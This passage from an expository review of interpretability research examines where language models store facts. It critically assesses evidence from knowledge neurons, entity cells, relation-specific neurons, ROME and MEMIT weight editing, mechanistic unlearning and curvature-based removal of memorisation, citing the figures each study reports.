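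It is unclear how much of this applies to trained language models. In small experiments, the number of parameters an MLP needs grows with the number of facts in the same way whether the MLP is trained or constructed. Dugan and colleagues also found that one geometric property of the answer vectors, which measures how easily they can be told apart, predicted the size that both kinds of MLP needed ($R^2 > 0.97$). These similarities concern how much an MLP can hold, so networks with quite different weights could share them. The remaining gap in efficiency suggests that the weights do differ.

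In their most realistic test, Garcia and colleagues used inputs and outputs of a middle MLP layer in Qwen3-0.6B as keys and values. Their construction stored up to 16,384 of these pairs with about the predicted number of parameters, so it doesn't require perfectly random vectors. But they built new weights for the test and did not examine whether Qwen's own weights have a similar form.

The artificial facts are also simpler than real ones. Each subject usually has a single token, the answers are random, and all the facts are equally common. Real names span several tokens, real facts predict each other, and some appear thousands of times more often than others. Nichani and colleagues left open whether larger models use similar memories. A direct test would compute the kernel $K$ of a trained layer on real names and check whether a simple function of the overlap between keys can predict it.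 One of the questions Garcia and colleagues list for future work is which kernels MLPs learn during training.

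## Switching single neurons off and on

According to storage theory, a trained model could devote whole neurons to a few very famous people or facts. To test whether any model does this, researchers look for a neuron that seems tied to a fact or a person, switch it off or turn it up while the model answers a question, and measure how the answer changes. Some of these experiments have been more encouraging than the work on Pythia. In one recent model, activating a single neuron is often enough to make it answer a question about someone the prompt doesn't name.

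### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. To find the neurons behind a fact, they gave the model a sentence such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every neuron at the blank by how much it contributed to the probability of "Dublin".

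Let $\bar w$ be a neuron's normal activity, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when we set the neuron to $w$ and leave the rest of the model alone. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha$$

This method, called integrated gradients, raises the neuron from zero to its normal activity and adds up the effect of each small increase. For a single neuron, the integral is $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, so the score equals how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

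A high-scoring neuron might respond to the wording of one sentence rather than to the fact, so Dai and colleagues used about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them. They adjusted the cut-off until facts had between two and five neurons on average, and ended up with an average of 4.13, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they chose the cut-off to make it small, so it does not show that four neurons are enough to hold a fact.

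Dai and colleagues tested the method on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts about different relations. The neurons also responded more strongly to web texts that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin than to texts that mentioned only Ireland. They concluded that these neurons express facts stored in the MLP layers.

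The suppression result is less impressive than it looks, because the score already selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The drop is also modest, since a 29% reduction lowers a probability of 60% to about 43%, which often leaves the same answer as the most likely one.

The neurons' location is another reason for caution. BERT produces its answer at the blank, so top-layer neurons there act near the end of the computation. In the earlier outline of recall, the lookup happens in early layers at the name. A late neuron could raise the probability of "Dublin" after other parts of the model had already retrieved it.

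### Influence without storage

The same search also finds neurons for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran it on BERT with sentences where "this" or "that" must match a singular noun, and "these" or "those" a plural one. They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "both", "two" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words.

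However, suppressing the neuron also made "scattered" less likely. English allows "scattered rioting", but "scattered" occurs more often before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2% of sentences. They cited earlier tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the data. They argued that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge.

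This argument is partly about what counts as knowledge. A model could store the capital of Ireland as a pattern of which words follow which, and most people would still want to know where that pattern is. The small effect that switching neurons off and on has on the model's choices is a more serious problem for the idea of knowledge neurons, because it suggests that most of what determines an answer lies outside them.

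*Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) proposed two stricter tests for neurons that an attribution method has selected. The sufficiency test silences every other neuron and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. The comprehensiveness test silences only the selected neurons and checks whether the answer changes. The overview *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports from this work that models can lose most of their MLP neurons without a significant change in their predictions. Silencing selected neurons can also affect predictions other than the intended ones. *GKnow* (2026) found that silencing neurons that integrated gradients had linked to gender stereotypes also made the models worse at predictions that depend on factual gender.

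The result hardest to reconcile with the original claim comes from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a study of the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh set the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, although it should have fallen if those neurons had stored the fact. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one.

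Largely the same neurons ranked highest for every question. Eight were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whose answers ranged from "Berlin" to "Jupiter". Many of these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the" and "and", so silencing them allows the model to give an answer that earlier layers have already prepared. Balogh also copied the neurons' activity from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's, for five pairs of countries, but this never made the model answer with the first country's capital. He thinks the neurons control how the model uses information rather than store it, and that they get high attribution scores because they have a lot of influence.

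This is a small study by one author of one layer in an old model. The last layer is also where we would least expect to find the lookup, so the result doesn't show what neurons in early layers do. By the formula above, silencing any one neuron with a high positive score should make the right answer less likely. If silencing 20 of them together makes it more likely, either their effects interact strongly or the scores differ from the ones in that formula. In both cases, a high score is not good evidence that a neuron stores a fact.

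### Neurons for a relation

Knowledge neurons were supposed to belong to whole facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that belong to a relation, such as "is the chief executive of", whichever company the question is about. They studied 12 relations in two sizes of Llama-2, a model family from Meta. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished questions about that relation from questions about the others, and kept the top 3,000 of about 836,000 in the smaller model. (They used a broader definition of a neuron, which includes the numbers that an MLP layer outputs.)

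They then set these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 other facts for each relation, with different subjects. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while silencing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the test questions shared no names with the ones used to find the neurons, the drop must have come from something the two sets of questions had in common. That could be the relation, or just the wording, because both sets used the same templates. Silencing the neurons also reduced accuracy on translated questions in most of the five other languages tested, so wording alone is an unlikely explanation.

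These neurons work as a large group. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of silenced neurons from 1,000 to 3,000, the smaller model lost 103 more answers across the 12 relations. Silencing only the additional 2,000 affected 25 of those answers. The model could apparently still give the other 78 as long as either the first 1,000 neurons or the additional 2,000 were working. The number of neurons that matter also varies a lot between relations. Silencing 50 neurons cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%, but accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after the researchers had silenced 50,000.

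The groups also overlapped. Those for people's mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and silencing one relation's neurons sometimes improved the model's performance on another. Facts the model still recalled after their relation's neurons were silenced tended to appear more often in a large collection of web text, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

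Most of the neurons were in the middle layers. They seem to help the model identify what the question is about or select the right kind of answer, which differs from recognising a particular person such as Michael Jordan. Finding 3,000 neurons with partly interchangeable roles also falls far short of explaining what each neuron does.

### Entity cells

The strongest evidence for single neurons concerns the recognition of people, places and other named things. Neuroscientists call a hypothetical brain cell that stands for one person a "grandmother cell". Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) traces the term to a 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin at MIT. Lettvin mocked the idea with a story about a surgeon who erases a patient's memory of his mother by deleting one cell, then goes looking for grandmother cells.

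Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for such neurons in seven language models and called them entity cells. They used 200 popular entities, including people, cities, countries and films. For each one, they gave the model short phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each neuron's activity as $z$, the number of standard deviations from its average over 399 unrelated prompts, and gave the neuron a stability score:

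$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the name and by about the same amount in every phrase. The top-scoring neuron in the whole model became the candidate for that entity.

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in one of the first six layers. Barack Obama's was neuron 10941 in layer 2. Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to the same neuron. The abbreviation "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" in several scripts. In a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, the top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 entities.

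Yona and colleagues next tested whether the model uses these neurons, since a neuron can respond reliably to something without affecting the answer. For example, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied how five models copy a web address from the prompt. They ranked single dimensions of attention heads by how informative they were and by how much damage removing them did. The same dimension came first in both rankings in only one model.

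For the suppression test, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activity by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. They measured recall on a scale where 1 is the model's normal performance and the baseline is its performance with unfamiliar names. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test, meaning that suppressing them greatly reduced recall for their own entity without disrupting the model in general.

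The injection test switches a neuron on instead of off. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the vector at X to the average over many entities, so that it represented a generic entity, and then turned up the neuron for Obama. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

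Qwen2.5-7B answered 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities correctly when the questions used the entities' real names, so the team tested only those 109. Injecting the right neuron recovered the answer to 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for the generic vector alone and 1.8% for a neuron belonging to a different entity. Using the top five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity. This is a large effect for a single neuron, and the result with the wrong neuron shows that it depends on which neuron the team injects.

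### How much the entity-cell tests establish

The stability score is fragile because Yona and colleagues calculated it from only two prompts per entity. A made-up example shows the problem:

| Neuron | $z$ in first prompt | $z$ in second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 11 | 1 | 121 |
| B | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 404 |

Neuron A responds far more strongly to the name, but neuron B ranks higher because its two values are almost equal. Among half a million neurons, some will have values this close by chance. This may be why some of the 200 candidates failed the suppression test, and the search may also have missed better ones.

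The score could also explain part of the concentration in early layers. The phrases differ only in the words before the name, and early layers have not yet mixed much of that context into the name's last token, so activity there will vary little between phrases whatever the neurons do. Yona and colleagues are right that the model's architecture does not force the top neurons to be in early layers, but the scoring formula favours those layers. The suppression and injection results do not have this problem.

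A factor of −3 is also a much stronger intervention than switching a neuron off, which would be a factor of 0. It reverses the neuron's output and triples its size, so later layers receive something like a strong signal against Obama. The test shows that later layers respond to this neuron's output, but not that the model needs the neuron. A model with several neurons for Obama might still work well without one of them, but make mistakes when one opposes the rest.

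In the injection test, the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average, and reported the best. They acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. Scoring only the first token may also inflate them. An answer counts as correct if the Obama neuron makes "Michelle" more likely, but a loose association between the two names could be enough to do that. Two questions per entity are also too few to establish whether a neuron affects everything the model knows about someone.

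Some neurons may respond to a word instead of an entity. The list of neurons for Qwen2.5-7B gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and for Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, where the researchers measured activity. The results for misspellings and other scripts show that at least some neurons respond to more than a particular token, but a neuron that responds to "Madrid" in any spelling would still not be a neuron for the club.

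This matters for the comparison with athletes because the difficult step in Pythia was combining a first name with a surname, and a neuron for "Paris" or "Canada" may not have to combine anything. Among the 48 people on the list, the neurons for 11 of the 16 with one-word names passed the suppression test, compared with 15 of the 32 with longer names. These numbers are too small to prove a difference. The neurons for Michael Jackson and Will Smith passed, and they are the best evidence that a single neuron can signal a combination, because both names are made of common parts.

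The effects were much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed an injection test that used up to five neurons. An entity passed the injection test if the neurons brought the right answer back to at least 30% of its normal probability and did clearly better than both controls.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
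|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, which had the best injection results outside the Qwen family, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall for the entity used as a control. The top neurons in Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, were in similar layers but had weaker effects. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data could explain why Qwen2.5-7B stands out. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication as of December 2026, so the strongest case for entity cells still depends on one model and one team's methods.

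### Different facts, different neurons

In Pythia, the neurons that affected one fact about Michael Jordan mostly did not affect another. Suppressing an entity cell, by contrast, should damage every fact about its entity. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they don't concern the same neurons in the same model.

Pythia may lack strong entity cells, as most of the models in the table above seem to. A neuron with a large effect on all nine facts about Jordan would have raised the correlations, so the low correlations suggest that Pythia has no such neuron in layers 2 to 6, which the Google DeepMind team tested. But the team would have missed an entity cell in Pythia's first two layers. Qwen2.5-7B has its top neuron in layer 0 or 1 for 17 of the 48 people, although layer numbers do not correspond exactly between models.

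The interventions also differed greatly in strength. The Google DeepMind team replaced each neuron's activity with its average over other athletes, which is much gentler than reversing and tripling it. If several neurons signal "Michael Jordan", replacing one neuron's activity with its average might hardly matter, while reversing it could damage every fact at once.

Both results could be true of the same model. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 detects Barack Obama and writes a direction for him to the residual stream. Different neurons in later layers could then read this direction and add his party, his wife's name and his birthplace. Most neurons would affect only some facts, as in Pythia, while the early neuron would affect them all. Researchers could check this by running the nine-facts test on Qwen2.5-7B with facts about one person, covering every layer and using the same gentle replacement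 throughout.

### Access and storage

In this hypothetical model, the later weights store the facts about Obama, and the neuron in layer 2 gives access to them. Suppressing the neuron would make the model unable to answer questions that use his name. The link between Obama and his wife would still be in the weights, and the model might still retrieve it if a question identified him as the 44th US president.

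Yona and colleagues report results that fit this picture, and they describe entity cells as neurons that "gate access to distributed factual circuits". But the results also fit a neuron whose own output weights encode many facts, like the imaginary neuron for Michael Jordan described earlier. In both cases, suppressing the neuron would damage recall and injecting it would restore recall. One could distinguish the two cases by checking whether linear maps can read the facts directly from the vector that the neuron writes. If the facts become readable only after later MLP layers process the vector, those layers must supply at least part of them.

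The same ambiguity affects experiments on whole layers. Hochman and colleagues note that a layer may be essential for recalling a fact because it retrieves part of the answer, prepares the name's vector for a later retrieval, or converts the answer into a form the model can use. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares memory in brains and language models, makes the similar point that a neuron in either can help retrieve a memory without storing all of it.

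Backup routes cause the opposite error by hiding the role of a neuron that does hold a fact. Hochman and colleagues found that the alternative sets of layers that could produce a fact were usually deeper and longer than the set the model normally used. Kadir and colleagues describe earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where several neurons carry the same fact, so the model can still recover it when one is missing.

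In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used knowledge neurons to study reasoning. They found that strengthening the recall of the facts a question depends on improved the model's answers, and that suppressing it made them worse. This finding only requires that the neurons affect recall, so it would hold even if critics are right that they do not store facts.

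The most relevant follow-up to the work on entity cells complicates the idea of a single place for each fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked models for the same fact in several formats, such as an open question, a multiple-choice question and a statement to judge true or false. For each combination of a fact and a format, they trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads that met three conditions:

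- Removing the set makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- Copying the set's activity into a prompt without the name restores the answer.
- Neither change affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

The researchers found such sets in all four models they tested. In OLMo-2-7B, for the official languages of countries, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying a set's activity restored between 69% and 102% of the accuracy the model had lost without the name. The researchers ran these tests on phrasings they had not used to train the masks.

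Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode the same fact separately for different tasks. The behaviour of OLMo-3-7B during training also supports this. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model could already produce a fact in one format but not in another, even though it could handle the second format for other facts.

This does not rule out entity cells. A neuron that recognises France would matter for questions about France in every format, so the third condition would exclude it from the selected sets. The selected components could connect a shared representation of France to a particular kind of question, and a model that fails to answer in one format may still store the fact but be unable to access it. But the experiments show that removing a fact's components for one kind of question can leave the model able to answer another kind.

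## Changing the weights: editing and removing facts

Interventions on neurons last only while the model processes a prompt. Researchers can also change the weights, so that the model permanently gives a new answer or loses an old one. Suppose someone alters a few weights, and the model then says that Michael Jordan plays baseball, however the question is worded, but still says that Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson play basketball. This person would seem to have found the fact in the weights and to know how the model stores it.

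Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made this argument explicitly in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, writing that an edit that carries over to rewordings of a fact and leaves other facts unchanged "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". But the MLP-swapping experiment showed that precise control does not require such an understanding. How much an edit proves therefore depends on how it works, particularly on how much the researchers leave to an optimiser.

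### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers record every internal vector. In the second run they add random noise to the embeddings of the name, which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third they add the noise again but restore one vector $h$ to its value from the normal run. The effect of $h$ is the amount of probability that comes back:

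$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions there recovered only 1.6.

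The researchers then developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second matrix of a single MLP layer as a linear associative memory. The key is the list of neuron activities at the last token of the name, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Average the neuron activities at "Needle" over 50 short random contexts. This gives the key $k_*$.
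2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at "Needle". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The formula uses the matrix $C$ to protect other facts. $C$ records how the layer's usual keys vary together, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. In the earlier example of a memory for capitals, France had the key $(1, 0)$ and Japan $(0.6, 0.8)$. For these two keys, $C^{-1}k_{\text{France}}$ is $(1, -0.75)$, which is at right angles to Japan's key, so changing the capital of France leaves the output for Japan unchanged. Without $C^{-1}$, the output for Japan would have changed by 60% as much as the output for France. A real layer handles far more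 keys than it has dimensions, so the formula can only keep the average disturbance small.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they compiled for the purpose. In the table, an edit to GPT-2 XL succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the true one. The last column gives the share of similar subjects for which the true answer is still more likely than the new one.

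| Method | Success | Success on rewordings | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits to the knowledge neurons discussed in the previous section barely did better than no edit. ROME's edits also affected text the model wrote freely. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. The edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it names as Seattle's landmark.

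ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $M_1$ the desired values, the change to a layer's matrix $W_0$ is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1$$

Here $R$ is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones, and $C_0$ is a scaled version of $C$. A larger scaling factor protects old facts more strongly but fits new ones less closely. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8.

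After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9% of the statements and 88.6% of the rewordings, but the share of similar subjects the model still got right fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, after 10,000 successive edits, scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every method compared had trouble changing an athlete's sport. MEMIT could not fully succeed on rewordings and also leave other athletes' sports unchanged.

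### Edits that work in the wrong place

If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects (correlation −0.13).

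One reason for the weak relationship is that ROME nearly always worked. It achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship for stricter measures, such as success on rewordings. They then tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, and that maximum came from an artificial task in which the model had to produce the right answer from a noisy name, as in causal tracing. The tests covered short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

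Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some of them do. Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. But it also means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored beforehand. Some researchers no longer use tracing to choose a layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applied ROME to moral judgements, used a software library's default layer instead.

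In the comments on the first post by Nanda and colleagues, one participant objected that ROME inserts "louder facts" that drown out the old ones. This is plausible because ROME edits only one layer. Suppose six layers each add some "basketball" at the last token of "Michael Jordan". ROME changes one of them, so gradient descent has to find a "baseball" vector strong enough to outweigh the other five. The model's answer alone doesn't show whether the old fact is gone or merely outweighed.

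An edit that really changes a stored fact should also last and coexist with the rest of the model's knowledge. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits to GPT-J one after another. The edits increasingly disturbed other facts and erased earlier edits, though ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT. Some single ROME edits had disabled a model outright, but researchers traced this to an inconsistency in the published code, so it isn't evidence against the idea behind the method.

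More recent evidence is also unfavourable. ROME and MEMIT both did badly in the 2026 comparison with MLP swapping, though only in a small, purpose-built transformer. MEMIT is still a standard point of reference, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent methods that locate a fact before editing it. Researchers can also distinguish ROME's edits from the surrounding weights. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the simple form of the change can reveal which layer someone edited, and the edited matrix can reveal which relation the fact involved. ROME therefore may not store facts the way training does.

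### Unlearning aimed at the lookup layers

The work on Pythia identified the stage at which its neurons look up an athlete's sport, but did not explain how they do so. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested in *Mechanistic Unlearning* whether this partial understanding helps to change or remove facts. They used the athletes from the Google DeepMind study and three larger models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, they trained probes to predict the sport after every layer and selected the MLP layers over which accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two.

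They then fine-tuned only these lookup layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, while also training the model to keep its other knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model, as well as parts chosen at random, by causal tracing, or by attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. The last two methods score a component by its effect on the final answer. In these models, they mostly selected later layers, which extract the sport rather than look it up, although causal tracing also selected some lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B.

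All the versions gave the new answers about equally well in the format used for training, but they differed on other tests. On multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than any others, by more than 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining restored as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

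Probing results suggest a reason. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe on the early layers could still recover the athletes' original sports almost perfectly. We would expect this if the objection about louder facts were right, though Guo and colleagues used fine-tuning here and did not test ROME's own update. After edits to the lookup layers, probes could recover much less of the original sport.

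In a related experiment, the researchers tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer and how they scored on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Parts trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
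| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 100% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so random guessing would score 25%. A score of 11% suggests that part of what the model learned was to avoid the answer "basketball". This weakness affects the experiments that remove a whole sport, but not those with randomly chosen athletes.

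The table also shows that training the whole model came fairly close to training the lookup layers. In relearning, the versions with no localisation or with randomly chosen parts were also competitive. Much of the advantage of training the lookup layers is therefore over methods that pointed to the wrong layers. The advantage over training the whole model is smaller, although it was still clear on the multiple-choice questions about individual athletes.

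These results fit with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether the model produces a new answer. Editing any of many layers can produce a new answer, but the choice of layer matters more for removing the old answer from the vector at the name. The understanding behind these edits is still very coarse. When Guo and colleagues edited 16 facts from CounterFact, the lookup layers they trained held about 1.13 billion weights, and gradient descent determined how each one changed. They also found that in these models, unlike in Pythia, attention heads after layer 2 affect how the sport is represented, and they left those heads out of the edits.

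### Separating memorisation from reasoning

Another approach is to look for weights that serve memorisation in general, without choosing a fact in advance. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this by measuring how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction, which they call the curvature of that direction.

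For a single memorised example, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change in the weights can break the memory. Averaged over many examples, directions that serve only a few memories have low curvature. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1. The directions with the highest average curvature are therefore those that many inputs share.

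Computing every curvature exactly is infeasible for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation. For a weight matrix $W$, they collected the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$ of the loss at the outputs over about 20 million tokens. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of $gg^T$, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ those of the average of $aa^T$. Then

$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,u_i v_j^T, \qquad c_{ij} = u_i^T W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i\mu_j$$

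They kept the highest-curvature terms that together made up 60% of the total, and set the other $c_{ij}$ to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
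| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Factual recall thus falls between recitation and reasoning, and somewhat closer to reasoning than arithmetic does. The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit barely changed accuracy on countries' largest cities but reduced accuracy on companies' chief executives by 78%. The researchers connect this difference to how often facts appear in training text, although they ranked relations by a rough proxy for frequency. It also fits the earlier finding that a single linear map could not recover chief executives from the vectors of company names.

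The method also removed memorised labels from a vision model. Merullo and colleagues trained the model on photographs, a tenth of which had random labels. After the edit, the share of randomly labelled photographs given their memorised label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given their true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67% to 71.7%. So researchers can remove most of the random labels together and leave the general rules in place, even if nobody can explain how a network stores those labels.

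The results for language models are harder to interpret. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and a simpler method that removed the smallest components of $W$, without measuring curvature, suppressed recitation almost as well in the 7B model. The edited layers also come late in the network, probably after most of the lookup at the name, so the loss of facts may reflect damage to later steps. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-curvature directions could contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms instead of memories, as the damage to arithmetic might suggest. Memories could also resurface after further training. Goodfire, the interpretability company where the researchers work, says in *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* that the edit can be "heavy-handed", but sees evidence that memories share a recognisable signature wherever they are in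 the model.

### How memorised text forms during training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how such memories arise in the Pythia family. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, continued with exactly the next 32. They call this recitation if the passage appears more than five times in the training data, and recollection if it appears at most five times.

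To explain the difference, they estimated how each update to the weights changes the model's loss on a passage $x$. The contribution of an update $u$ is

$$I(x) = -\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi(x), u)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the average gradient of the passage's loss over the training step, and $u$ is the amount subtracted from the weights. A positive cosine means that the update helps the model predict the passage, and a negative one means that it causes forgetting. In Pythia-1B, the cosine between a passage and its own update was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for passages the model did not memorise. Updates from other training data tended to undo the recited passages, but had little effect on the recollected ones. This would explain why some passages need many repetitions and others don't.

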